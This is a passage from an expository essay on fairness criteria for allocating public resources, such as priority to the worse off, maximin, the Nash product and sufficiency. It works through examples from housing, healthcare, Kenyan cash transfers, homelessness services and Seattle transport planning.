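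*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) presented computer scientists with this choice early on: a fair model could give everyone an equal chance of a benefit, or it could minimise harm to the least advantaged. Unequal error rates can still be a sign of discrimination, so a public body may want to limit them with a constraint.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit compared badly off people to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe because of how high up they are and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, Ruth's claim to receive help depends on her being at 2 and would be no weaker if Joan moved away.

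The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a more formal argument based on three conditions. First, moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one should be an improvement if it narrows the gap between them and leaves the total unchanged. Second, people whom a choice doesn't affect should make no difference to it. Third, a very small change in people's wellbeing shouldn't overturn a clear ranking. Among rules that treat people impartially and count every gain as good, only versions of the priority criterion meet all three. The sum criterion fails the first condition and leximin fails the third.

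Uncertainty causes the most trouble for the priority criterion, and public services nearly always act on forecasts. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve imagine a patient who will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability. Doctors must treat her before they know which.

| | If severe | If slight | Average wellbeing | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
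| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.29 |

Anandi's expected wellbeing is higher with the treatment for the slight impairment, but a health service that averaged square roots of wellbeing would give her the other treatment. It would be acting against her interests even though the choice affects nobody else.

Defenders can reply that priority is a rule for settling conflicts between people, so it shouldn't apply to Anandi. Or they can work out each person's expected wellbeing first and apply *g* afterwards, which gives her the treatment she would want. The second reply has an awkward result when a coin toss will put one of two people at 80 and the other at 20. Each has an expected wellbeing of 50, so the toss counts as no worse than a guaranteed 50 for both, even though it is certain to leave one of them at 20.

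Nobody has shown which function *g* is correct. Adler and Norheim treat this as a strength because policymakers can choose the degree of priority they find reasonable. A claimant might see it as a way for officials to pick the number that suits them. In 2022 Adler and Norheim reported that the priority criterion had not yet had much influence on government practice, so there is little practical experience to judge by.

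A public body must also decide whether "worse off" refers to people's present condition or their whole lives. Philosophers usually mean whole lives, which changes the answer for the invented liver patients Margaret and Daniel. A doctor who looked only at how close each was to death would call Margaret worse off, but Daniel is worse off if length of life stands in for lifetime wellbeing. If only the next five years are in doubt, Margaret would on average live to 62.7 without the liver and 66.4 with it, while Daniel would live to 32.4 or 34.5. The total is larger if Margaret gets the liver, but the Nash product is larger if Daniel does, because his gain is a bigger proportion of his shorter life.

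### Maximin and the price of a tiny gain

Maximin gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however small their gain and however many other people lose as a result. It would rank an option that put Ruth, Omar and Joan all at 5.01 above Z, even though that option would take three points from Joan to give Ruth and Omar a hundredth of a point each.

In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone in a group has a serious chronic illness, and one man, Darsh, also has occasional headaches. A drug could either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else. Leximin requires giving the drug to Darsh, even if it could have cured thousands.

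One reply is that this applies maximin to the wrong kind of decision. Rawls, who is most closely associated with maximin, proposed it for a society's basic institutions, not for single treatments. Maximin also needs less information. Officials only have to compare people's levels of wellbeing, whereas the sum and priority criteria require them to know how large each person's gain would be. This is an advantage where measurement is poor, but it doesn't make the decision about Darsh any more acceptable.

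Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but under their crisis plans they aim to save as many people as they can. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) tried to express this as a single criterion and found that simply switching between two rules can produce contradictions.

Their example has one ventilator and two patients, and the numbers here are invented to illustrate it. The ventilator multiplies each patient's chance of survival by 1.6, so the weaker patient's chance would rise from 20 to 32 per cent and the stronger patient's from 50 to 80. Suppose a hospital defines a crisis as welfare below 40 per cent, and applies the sum criterion, using the average chance, in a crisis and maximin otherwise. If it applies the sum criterion, the stronger patient gets the ventilator and the average chance is 50 per cent, so there was no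 crisis. If it applies maximin, the weaker patient gets the ventilator and the lowest chance is 32 per cent, so there was a crisis.

Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by blending the two rules. In the simplest version, the welfare level *v* has to satisfy

*v* = (1 − *v*) × average + *v* × minimum.

The higher welfare is, the more the worst-off patient counts. Solving the equation gives *v* = average / (1 + average − minimum). Treating the stronger patient scores 0.385 and treating the weaker one scores 0.376, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator. If the weaker patient's chances without it were 50 per cent and the stronger patient's were 60 per cent, treating the weaker patient would score 0.636 and treating the stronger one 0.593, so the weaker patient would get it.

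The direction of the shift is a moral choice. Echenique and colleagues also describe criteria that give the worst-off more weight as conditions worsen, and cite governments that moved education spending towards vulnerable pupils during crises.

### The Nash product

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues that the Nash product combines fairness with efficiency rather than merely compromising between them. The product is appealing partly because it avoids some of the difficulty of comparing different people's wellbeing. If the council discovered that Ruth had misunderstood the questionnaire and that her scores should all be ten times larger, the option with the largest sum would change from X to Z. Y would still have the largest product, because every option's product would grow tenfold.

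The product does depend on where the scale puts zero. If the questionnaire ran from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the products for X, Y and Z would be 4,332, 4,256 and 4,050, and the council would choose X, although nobody's life had changed. The product is easier to defend for years of life and household income, which have a natural zero, than for the many wellbeing scales that don't. Where only the differences between levels are meaningful, a council could instead use a family of functions introduced by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, which keep the same ranking if everyone's score rises by the same amount.

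### Enough for everyone

Under the sufficiency criterion, the council's choice depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is 5, the council chooses Z. If it is 4, all three residents reach it under both Y and Z, and the council chooses Y if it breaks the tie by total wellbeing. If it is 9, the council chooses X, which leaves Ruth at 2.

Counting the people who reach the threshold also rewards a service for helping those just below it. If the threshold is 5, lifting one person from 4.9 to 5 counts for more than lifting another from 1 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that avoids this by applying the priority criterion to wellbeing below the threshold and using wellbeing above it only to break ties. But this version has a problem like maximin's, because a tiny gain for someone just under the threshold outweighs any gain for people just over it.

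The best case for a threshold is that at some point people have enough. The philosopher Roger Crisp has pointed out that few of us worry about the gap between the rich and the super-rich. Similarly, a food bank has no reason to care which of two well-fed households eats better. The public can also easily check whether a threshold has been met if it concerns something definite, such as whether every home is warm enough. A threshold is harder to defend for a general wellbeing score, because a score of 5, for example, doesn't mark any particular change in a person's life.

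### Equality and levelling down

A person can give priority to the worse off without thinking that inequality is bad in itself. Egalitarians do think so, and therefore face what Parfit called the levelling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, making the better off as badly off as everyone else must be an improvement in at least one respect, even though it helps nobody.

The variance formula can produce this result in full. With λ = 1, the residents' present levels of 2, 5 and 8 score −1, while 2, 2 and 2 would score 2. A council that followed the formula would make Omar and Joan as miserable as Ruth. Reducing λ to 0.2 avoids that, but a small gain to anyone more than 2.5 points above the average still lowers the score.

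Moderate egalitarians avoid the practical danger by holding that levelling down always makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) thought this missed the point, because a theory can also be wrong about what makes an outcome better or worse. Moderates still believe something is good about Omar and Joan sinking to 2.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin defends equality by rejecting the objection's assumption that an outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He points to cases like that of a woman who can conceive now and have a child whose life is barely worth living, or wait two months and have a different child who will be happy. Having the first child seems worse, yet it isn't worse for that child, who would otherwise never exist, or for anyone else. So perhaps equality can also be good without being good for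 anyone.

Supporters of priority can accept the point about the two children and still reject equality. The encyclopedia compares four people at 1, 1, 5 and 5 with the same four at 3, 7, 10 and 15. An egalitarian has to say that the first outcome is better in one way, even though everyone is worse off. For a service whose job is to help people, this is a good reason to prefer the priority criterion.

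Egalitarians and people who give priority to the worse off may disagree less about decisions than about the reasons for them. The encyclopedia describes a theorem that any priority ranking can also be written as total wellbeing minus some measure of inequality, so both sides could use the same software.

Lara Buchak takes a position between them in *Relative Priority*. She argues that a person's good counts for more when others are better off, though inequality is not bad in itself. This leads to weights based on rank, such as 3 for the worst-off person, 2 for the next and 1 for the best off. With those weights, X, Y and Z all score 33. Buchak's argument resembles Harsanyi's, except that the person choosing a society's rules is cautious and gives extra weight to the chance of ending up near the bottom.

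The drawback of rank weights is that people unaffected by a choice can change which option ranks higher. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Able and Baker could have wellbeing levels of 50 and 100 or of 54 and 90, while a third man, Rick, has the same level either way. If Rick is at 70, the more equal option is better, by 392 to 390. If he is at 10, the less equal option is better, by 230 to 228.

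### Turning a criterion into an algorithm

The priority criterion is the easiest of these to add to an existing ranked list. Suppose a support service would raise any resident's wellbeing by two points. With square roots, the gain in score is 0.59 for Ruth, 0.41 for Omar and 0.33 for Joan. Because each person's gain doesn't depend on anyone else's, the council can sort people by gain and help as many as it has places for, as it would with the sum criterion.

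Maximin is less useful for choosing from a list of people. If two people are at wellbeing level 2 and there is only one place, the lowest level will be 2 whoever gets it, so maximin gives no guidance. Leximin does, because it ranks an outcome with one person at 2 above an outcome with two people at 2.

Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, studied services that hand out the same kind of help again and again, such as tutoring sessions. Their algorithm sets each person's chance of getting a place. It begins without knowing how much anyone benefits, makes optimistic estimates, and corrects them as results come in. Suppose one session is available each week, and Kit gains 2 points from a session, Lena 4 and Musa 8. Once the algorithm knew this, it would set these chances:

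| Criterion | Kit | Lena | Musa | Expected total gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Nash product | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4.67 |
| Maximin | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 3.43 |

Maximising the Nash product with equal weights amounts to a lottery in which everyone has the same chance, so the school wouldn't need to measure anyone's progress. Under maximin, Kit gets the most sessions because each one helps him less than it helps the others, and this makes everyone's expected gain equal.

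This odd treatment of the worst off follows from the model's assumption that people who get no help have a wellbeing of zero. The "worst-off" pupil is therefore the one who benefits least, who may well be top of the class. Pardeshi and colleagues think the model could be extended to people who start at different levels, and a public service would need that extension before using the model.

For most of the criteria tested, the computation for each round grows only slightly faster than the number of people, so computing time is not an obstacle here. Learning takes longer. In simulations with 50 people, the total shortfall from the best possible allocation grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round kept shrinking. But the shortest run tested was 1,000 rounds, or about 19 years of weekly sessions, and the model assumes that people's benefits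 never change.

Pardeshi and colleagues recognise that the choices of the degree of inequality aversion and the weights are moral judgements. They recommend value-sensitive design for making these choices, though they did not use it themselves, and they do not say how stakeholders would turn their views into a number.

Some criteria are hard to compute even when all the facts are known. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) studies how to share electricity when a country cannot supply every household at once, and measures each household's wellbeing by the share of time it has power. Even deciding whether every household can have power at least half the time is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is hard because planners may have to split households with different demands into two groups that need exactly the same amount of power.

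The paper does give a fast method that gets as close to the leximin solution as planners want, provided the power lines branch like a tree. The method repeatedly solves an easier problem, maximising a weighted sum. In a small example, three households each need 2 kilowatts and the station supplies 4. Household 2 gets its power through household 1, while household 3 has its own line. Households 2 and 3 can't both be on, because household 1 would have to be on as well, so they get half the day each and household 1 has power all day. Strict equality would require cutting off household 1 for half the day, which would help nobody. Maximin ranks the two plans equally, but leximin favours the plan that keeps household 1 on all day.

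A public body might also ask a language model to allocate resources sensibly instead of using a formula. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, since superseded, by having them distribute tasks among 12 recipients of differing ability. Most favoured productive recipients at the expense of equality. This tendency was stronger when the length of their answers was limited and weaker when the prompt contained threats or temptations. On a score that multiplied efficiency by equality, assigning tasks at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and giving each task to whoever had received the fewest scored higher than all of them. The recipients were other language models, so the results may not carry over to welfare offices. Still, an office that delegated the choice in this way would be adopting a criterion it had not chosen, which a change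 of wording could alter.

### What the data must show, and how much one person matters

The way a public body asks people for their views can rule out some criteria. Suppose it asks each resident which of two housing schemes they prefer, and the answers split evenly. Residents may hardly mind which scheme goes ahead, or each scheme may be a disaster for half of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes proofs that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these situations, so a system trained on the answers can't reliably favour the option with broad appeal, as the Nash product would. Slightly richer questions that reveal how strongly people feel can in principle solve this.

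Other criteria are extremely sensitive to a single record. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) designed ways to distribute aid under differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data will hardly affect what the system reveals to others. They point out that if one person has a welfare of 0, the product and the minimum of the population's welfare are both 0, whatever everyone else's welfare is. To hide that person's data, the system would have to add so much random noise that the result might be useless. One person's data can change the sum only slightly, so they maximised the sum and left the other criteria for later work. They acknowledge that the sum is the same whether half the population is at 1 and half at 0, or everyone is at 0.5.

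A designer who treats privacy only as a constraint could end up using the sum criterion for technical reasons, even though nobody decided that distribution doesn't matter. Ordinary mistakes can also affect distribution unintentionally. If a clerk enters 0 for a missing answer, a maximin system may give the next place to someone who doesn't need it.

The conflict with privacy may be less severe in practice than in theory. *Tradeoffs in Privacy, Welfare, and Fairness for Facility Location* (2026) considers where to put a shared facility when people's locations are private. It measures how much total wellbeing is lost by protecting privacy and how much the worst-affected person loses. No method can keep both losses small for every possible dataset, but the proof relies on unusual patterns that many real datasets don't contain. Without those patterns, a planner can protect privacy while keeping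 both losses small.

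## Greatest need or greatest benefit

To apply the priority criterion, a council has to know how badly off each resident is and how much a service would improve her life. Most scoring systems estimate how badly off residents are, or something close to it, but not how much the service would help them.

Need is how badly off someone is. Risk is how likely a bad outcome is if they get no help. Benefit is how much better the outcome would be with help. The council with one vacant flat could rank its three applicants by any of these. Its table already gave each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission if refused the flat. Suppose the council also knew each person's risk if housed.

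| Applicant | Risk if refused | Risk if housed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 58, sleeping rough | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Woman of 22, sleeping on friends' sofas | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Man of 35, living with his mother | 55% | 20% | 35 points |

The man who sleeps rough has the highest risk and probably the greatest need, but the man who lives with his mother would benefit most from a flat. A high risk means that something bad is likely to happen, whether or not a flat would prevent it.

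### Why scores rarely measure benefit

Officials can assess need by asking people about their lives. An analyst can predict risk by checking which past applicants who got no help ended up in hospital. Benefit is harder to assess because it is the difference between how a person does with help and how they would have done without it, and only one of these can be observed. If the council houses the man of 58, it will never find out how he would have done on the street.

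A randomised trial avoids this problem for groups of people. If chance decides who gets a flat, the housed and the refused are alike on average, so a later difference between them is the effect of the flat. A large trial can also show which kinds of people gain most. Where flats are scarce, the council has to refuse most applicants even without a trial, so refusing people at random may be less cruel than it sounds.

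Without a trial, analysts have to assume that chance effectively determined who got help among people who look the same in the records. Caseworkers usually have reasons that the records leave out. If they house whoever looks most unwell, the people they house may go to hospital more often than those they refuse, and an analyst who overlooks this could wrongly conclude that housing makes people ill. The UK's liver scheme, which ranks patients by benefit, also relies on past records rather than a trial.

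### Cash transfers in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised trial to compare giving money to the poorest households with giving it to those that would gain most. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly, the non-governmental organisation that ran the cash-transfer programme in Siaya County, western Kenya. The study did not use value-sensitive design.

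Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) describe the design in a working paper with the same title. The study covered 653 villages. Households were eligible if they had a thatched roof rather than a metal one, as 35 to 40 per cent did. The researchers randomly assigned areas to have either two-thirds or one-third of their villages get the programme, then chose those villages at random. In the chosen villages, every eligible household received 87,000 Kenyan shillings with no conditions attached. This was worth about $1,000 at market exchange rates, or $1,871 after adjusting for Kenyan prices, and equalled three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending. The money arrived by phone in three payments over eight months.

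The analysis used 4,749 eligible households from villages with and without the programme. Interviewers visited them before the payments and again 9 to 31 months after the planned start. The researchers took 16 facts from the first visit of the kind that welfare agencies already collect, such as household size, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before.

They then trained two machine-learning models, both of which average the results of many decision trees. One predicted how much each household would consume per person without the cash. The other predicted how much the cash would raise the household's total consumption. To stop the models from memorising the data, the researchers split the households into five parts and made predictions for each part using models trained on the other four. They repeated this with 150 random splits. The half with the lowest predicted consumption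 became the "most deprived" group, and the half with the largest predicted gains became the "most impacted". A household could be in both groups or in neither. The researchers did the same for assets and income.

The table shows each group's actual outcomes in price-adjusted dollars. Levels are per person without the cash, and gains are for the whole household.

| Outcome | Level, poorest half | Level, biggest gainers | Gain, poorest half | Gain, biggest gainers | Share of poorest half also among biggest gainers |
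|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption | 503 | 911 | 247 | 405 | 26% |
| Assets | 53 | 336 | 154 | 188 | 26% |
| Yearly income | 170 | 323 | 79 | 94 | 45% |

For consumption and assets, only about a quarter of the poorest households were also among the biggest gainers, compared with the half or so expected if poverty and gains were unrelated. A programme aimed at one group would therefore mostly miss the other.

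The evidence for a conflict is strongest for consumption. Even there, the working paper's 95 per cent interval for the $159 gap in gains runs from $268 in favour of the biggest gainers to $31 in favour of the poorest. A separate test rejected the hypothesis that everyone's consumption rose by the same amount, but did not reject the same hypothesis for assets or income.

The poorest half, however, gained about as much as the biggest gainers on a hunger index based on questions such as how often people skipped meals. In total value of food consumed, the poorest half gained $73 and the biggest gainers $131. Haushofer and colleagues put more weight on the total because the index measures hunger per person and so understates the benefit of helping a large family.

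Household size was also the best predictor of both poverty and gains. The households that gained most averaged six members and the poorest averaged three, although GiveDirectly paid every household the same amount. The average gain in consumption divided by average household size is about $67 a person for the households that gained most and $83 for the poorest. The larger total gain therefore comes from each payment reaching twice as many people. The conflict might have been much weaker if GiveDirectly had paid per person, but the trial cannot show this.

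### How much inequality aversion it takes

A planner could fund half of the households. To find out whom the planner should choose, the researchers compared gains at different levels of consumption using a function from Kolm's family, in which the parameter α measures aversion to inequality. The third column of the table, calculated from the group averages, gives the weight on an extra dollar for someone in the poorest half relative to an extra dollar for someone among the biggest gainers.

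| α | Certain sum worth as much as a coin toss for $100 or nothing | Relative weight on the poorest half | Chosen households that are in the poorest half | Chosen households that are among the biggest gainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | $49 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | $49 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | $41 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | $33 | 455 | 96% | 29% |

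An α of about 0.001 matches the choices that people in a Nairobi laboratory made about risky sums of money. A planner using the sum criterion could adopt this value to allow for the diminishing usefulness of money. Just over half of the households chosen would then come from the poorest half. A planner using the priority criterion would need a higher α.

A planner chooses almost entirely from the poorest half only if α is 0.0075 or more. Someone that cautious would accept $41 instead of the coin toss, which sounds fairly ordinary. But when the same α is applied to whole households' living standards, a dollar for the average person in the poorest half counts 21 times as much as one for the average person among the biggest gainers. This supports Haushofer and colleagues' conclusion that targeting only the poorest is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

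But few planners would want to target only the biggest gainers either. Their average gain was 1.64 times that of the poorest half, so a planner who had to choose one group would choose the poorest half if its gains counted more than 1.64 times as much. That threshold corresponds to an α of roughly 0.0012, only slightly above the laboratory estimate. The calculation is crude because it treats everyone in a group as average, but it suggests that the study mainly supports using both kinds of information and gives little reason to prefer benefit to need when an agency can use only one.

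The shape of the function matters too. With the Atkinson formula, 43 per cent of the chosen households come from the poorest half when γ is 1, and only 64 per cent do even when γ is 4. The researchers had to add a constant to everyone's predicted consumption before using this formula, because some predictions were negative.

The statistical method also matters. Ordinary regression, which many agencies use to score poverty, predicted that the households it identified as the biggest gainers would gain $821 in consumption. They gained $351, only $16 more than the households it identified as the poorest. According to Haushofer and colleagues, the simpler method makes planners think they can reach very poor people and achieve very large gains at the same time. An agency using it would probably not notice that it had to choose between the two.

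The choice matters a great deal to widows, who headed or answered the survey for about a fifth of the households. By the study's figures, choosing the poorest half by consumption would reach nearly all of them, while choosing the biggest gainers would reach about a third. Haushofer and colleagues warn that targeting by gain could deepen existing inequalities, since people who face discrimination may be less able to make use of the money. They suggest these people may need longer support or a different kind of help. The researchers followed a single large payment for less than three years and could not determine which recipients helped their neighbours most by spending the money locally.

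### Vulnerability scores in Los Angeles

Public services for homeless people have mostly ranked applicants by need and risk. In Los Angeles, where about 75,000 people were homeless in January 2024, caseworkers use a survey called the VI-SPDAT, short for Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. It asks 35 questions about a person's housing history, risks, daily functioning and health, and the answers produce a score from 0 to 17. People who scored 8 or more used to join the queue for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with help from a case manager. Those with higher scores went first.

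White applicants tended to score higher than others, and researchers found that the survey did not accurately measure how vulnerable people were. Its creators have repeatedly pointed out they never intended it for matching people to homes. The city's homelessness authority has since revised the survey and now uses the score to decide who is eligible, rather than to rank people.

In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues asked 13 policymakers who influence these rules what they thought of an alternative based on benefit. The interviews resemble the empirical investigations of value-sensitive design, although the researchers did not use that method. As an example, the researchers presented an AI tool that others had trained on the city's past records. The tool estimates how likely each person is to leave homelessness if given permanent supportive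 housing, short-term rent assistance or services alone. It then assigns each person to a queue for one of these so that as many people as possible leave homelessness. The estimates suggested that about 300 more people would do so than under the old policy, an increase of 2 per cent.

Twelve of the 13 finished with a positive or mixed view of using AI for matching, and most wanted people to stay involved in the decisions. They hoped it would relieve overworked caseworkers and reduce human bias. One opposed it throughout, believing a computer would sever a human connection.

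Many of them distrusted the data either approach would need. Some thought VI-SPDAT scores were inflated, because applicants know a high score leads to housing and caseworkers want to get their clients housed. A newer caseworker might also ask the questions badly. The records can hide large differences in need, since a man with a prosthetic leg and asthma could have the same two boxes ticked, for disability and chronic illness, as a man with schizophrenia and serious lung disease.

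The tool's measure of benefit was no better. Staff often record that someone has moved in but do not follow up. One policymaker said there was little data to answer the question "Was this good?" The tool also treated all supportive housing as the same, although some buildings are in much worse areas than others. A shared shelter might traumatise someone who has spent years in jail, and a 19-year-old may not want a flat that suits a man of 50. Applicants can turn down an offer, and a model that leaves out their preferences will overestimate how much an offer would help them.

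The policymakers also disagreed about fairness between racial groups. Black applicants in Los Angeles receive permanent supportive housing at least as often as other groups but return to homelessness much more often. One version of the tool gave each racial group the same chance of supportive housing, and the other gave each the same chance of leaving homelessness. Earlier research found that a single policy is very unlikely to do both. One policymaker preferred equal access to housing because past discrimination could distort predictions of who would succeed. Another objected that not everyone needs supportive housing.

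These interviews are better evidence of officials' views than of applicants'. Only two of the 13 participants had been homeless, and the researchers recruited through a contact at the homelessness authority. Applicants' views have to be inferred from reports that they shade their answers and refuse some offers. Both could mean that applicants reject how the city measures their needs, but people desperate for a home might exaggerate on any form.

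### Conflicts over the data in Austin

In *A feeling for the data*, Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues studied how officials and charities in Austin, Texas, deal with conflicts of values when they use data to reduce homelessness. Austin also used the VI-SPDAT. The team, which included city employees, interviewed 31 people: 14 from nonprofits, 12 from local or state government, four from the organisation that coordinates homeless services and one academic. Each described one recent project that had gone well, one that had been frustrating and one that was unresolved. The researchers cited earlier value-sensitive design work with homeless people, but their own method was to sort the interviews by theme.

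Their title refers to an understanding of where data came from and what is wrong with it. They think analysts can best gain this understanding by watching people collect the data. It would help with the Los Angeles scores, because someone who had sat through a few surveys would know why the answers drift upwards. But it would not be enough to measure benefit because, as Slota and colleagues note, analysts who have no evidence of what would otherwise have happened may be unable to tell what effect an automated tool has.

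One of the team's research questions was how to balance access to data against values such as privacy. This conflict is sharper when a service optimises for benefit than when it optimises for need. A caseworker can assess need in one conversation, but measuring benefit means tracking people for months or years, including those the service turned away, who have little reason to agree to it.

### The paradox of prioritisation

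Some groups will do better than others whether a service ranks people by need or by benefit. Moon and Guha (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that ranking itself makes these differences severe when resources are scarce. Agencies adopt ranking to use scarce resources well, but according to Moon and Guha it can increase people's sense of inequality when resources are scarcest. Their analysis is mathematical and does not use value-sensitive design.

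They compare two rules. Under hierarchical prioritisation, an agency helps everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, and draws lots in the category where the money runs out. Under weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the places. For each rule, they work out how likely people from different groups are to get help, then compare the groups by the absolute difference between their chances and by the ratio of one chance to the other.

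Their example uses shelter records from a large North American city. Under the hierarchical rule, families come before single adults, and refugee claimants are more likely than other people to be in families. If the city can house 5 per cent of the shelter population, refugee claimants have a 5.5 per cent chance of getting a home and everyone else has 4.4 per cent. An official may see a gap of about one percentage point, but a person who is not a refugee claimant may see that claimants are 26 per cent more likely to get a home. Giving 70 per cent of places to families and 30 per cent to single adults reduces the 26 per cent to 13 per cent.

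Moon and Guha also make the stronger claim that under the hierarchical rule the ratio can become arbitrarily large as resources become scarce. An example shows where this claim goes wrong. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each. The top category contains 60 people from A and 20 from B, and everyone else is in the bottom category. The weighted rule again reserves 70 per cent of beds for the top category.

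| Beds | Hierarchical: chance for A and B | Ratio | Weighted: chance for A and B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% and 2% | 3 | 5% and 3% | 1.67 |
| 40 | 30% and 10% | 3 | 25% and 15% | 1.67 |
| 80 | 60% and 20% | 3 | 50% and 30% | 1.67 |
| 140 | 80% and 60% | 1.33 | 74% and 48% | 1.54 |

Cutting the number of beds from 140 to 80 raises the ratio under the hierarchical rule, but cutting it further makes no difference. Once only the top category gets any help, the ratio depends on who is in that category. If B had only one person there, the ratio would be enormous with either 80 beds or 8. Moon and Guha's formula for very small budgets gives the same result. An agency worried about extreme disparities should therefore look first at how it defines the top category, which again means choosing between need and benefit. In Kenya, that choice determines whether widows are near the front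 or the back of the queue.

The claim about how people experience ranking is plausible but untested. Moon and Guha did not ask anyone in a shelter whether they compare their chances with those of refugees, or whether they compare by ratio. With 5 per cent of people housed, nearly everyone in both groups is refused, and that may matter to them more than the gap between the groups. Interviews like those used in value-sensitive design could help test the claim.

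A smaller ratio is not always fairer, either. If families suffer more in shelters than single adults do, moving places from families to single adults narrows the gap between refugees and others by helping people with weaker claims. A lottery would remove the gap, but Moon and Guha accept that a lottery may be indefensible when some people's needs are much more acute. The weighted rule can also waste places, because in its basic form it does not reassign places that a category cannot use. With 140 beds in the example, it reserves 98 for a top category of 80 people, so 18 beds stay empty and both groups have a worse chance of a bed than under the hierarchical rule.

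## Values that cannot be put on one scale: city planning with UrbanSim

Everyone in the shelter example wanted a bed, so the only dispute was over who should get one. City planners face a different problem when they choose between a faster road, a quieter waterfront and a lower cost. Minutes, quiet and dollars have no obvious common unit, so the choice could be hard even if every resident agreed with the planner about what matters.

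Values are incommensurable when there is no common unit for ranking all the options. The UK's liver patients compete with each other, but doctors can compare their gains in years of life. Planners have no such unit for comparing a minute's delay with a view of the sea. They can still settle easy cases, since a road that saves drivers one second and destroys a park is plainly bad. The choice is hard when each option is much better in one way and much worse in another.

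Suppose a planner can't say whether a tunnel or a street is better. If the two were equally good, cutting the tunnel's price by $1 million should make the tunnel better. If she still can't say which is better after the cut, they were not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that neither is better, nor are they equally good. Other philosophers doubt that this relation exists, and the planner may just not know which option is better.

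### Arrow's theorem, with values in place of voters

Seattle had to make a choice of this kind about the Alaskan Way Viaduct, an elevated highway along its waterfront. Borning's *The UrbanSim Project* notes that the viaduct dated from 1953, stood near a fault line and was damaged by an earthquake in 2001. The state's transport department (WSDOT) considered two kinds of tunnel and a new elevated road, and preferred a bored tunnel, according to its *Alaskan Way Viaduct Replacement Project Final EIS*. Another option was to remove the viaduct and rely on surface streets.

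| Option | Extra travel time per trip | Cost | Waterfront rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bored tunnel | 1 minute | $4 billion | 9 |
| New elevated road | None | $2.5 billion | 2 |
| Surface streets | 6 minutes | $1.5 billion | 7 |

The tunnel's cost and the six-minute delay are estimates from the University of Washington's *Razing Seattle's viaduct doesn't guarantee nightmare commutes, model says* (2011). The other figures are hypothetical. The waterfront rating is the hardest to defend, because someone has to decide whether it should reflect noise, views or the ease of walking to the water. Peter Kroes and Ibo van de Poel argue, in a chapter summarised by the Delft Design for Values Institute, that measuring a value always requires further value judgments like this. They don't think this makes the measurements arbitrary, because technical codes and standards can help people reach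 a justified consensus.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting procedure can combine voters' rankings and meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Van de Poel and other design researchers apply the theorem to a single designer by putting values in the place of voters. Each value gives a ranking of the options, and the designer wants a procedure that turns these into one overall ranking. The conditions are:

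- The procedure ranks every pair of options consistently, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- It works for any set of rankings.
- An option that is better than another on every value ranks above it overall.
- The order of two options doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- No single value settles the overall ranking every time.

With at least two values and three options, no procedure that uses only the rankings can meet all five.

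Some obvious procedures for ranking Seattle's options fail. Suppose the city compares two options at a time and prefers the one that is better on more values. The elevated road beats the tunnel on travel time and cost, the tunnel beats surface streets on travel time and the waterfront, and surface streets beat the elevated road on the waterfront and cost. The ranking is circular, which breaks the first condition.

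The city could instead give each option two points for coming first on a value and one for coming second. All three options then score three points. But if the city drops surface streets from the list and gives one point for each win, the elevated road beats the tunnel by two points to one. Removing a third option has changed the order of those two, which breaks the fourth condition. Ranking by travel time alone avoids both problems but breaks the fifth condition. Giving cost two votes doesn't help either, since an extra vote works like an extra value.

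*The Role of Social Choice Theory and Arrow's Theorem in Engineering Design*, from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that researchers disagree about how far Arrow's theorem applies to design. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, separate the problem of combining people's preferences from that of combining measurements of how designs perform. Measurements often give the size of a difference as well as the ranking. Seattle's planners, for example, know that surface streets are six minutes slower than the elevated road. Extra information of the right kind can provide a way round the theorem, but precise figures for minutes and dollars don't establish how many dollars a minute is worth.

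### Six ways to handle the conflict

Van de Poel discusses six methods for dealing with conflicting values. Cost–benefit analysis, direct trade-offs and maximin avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming that the values share some kind of scale. Satisficing, judgment and innovation don't need a shared scale, but they may not identify a single best option for the city.

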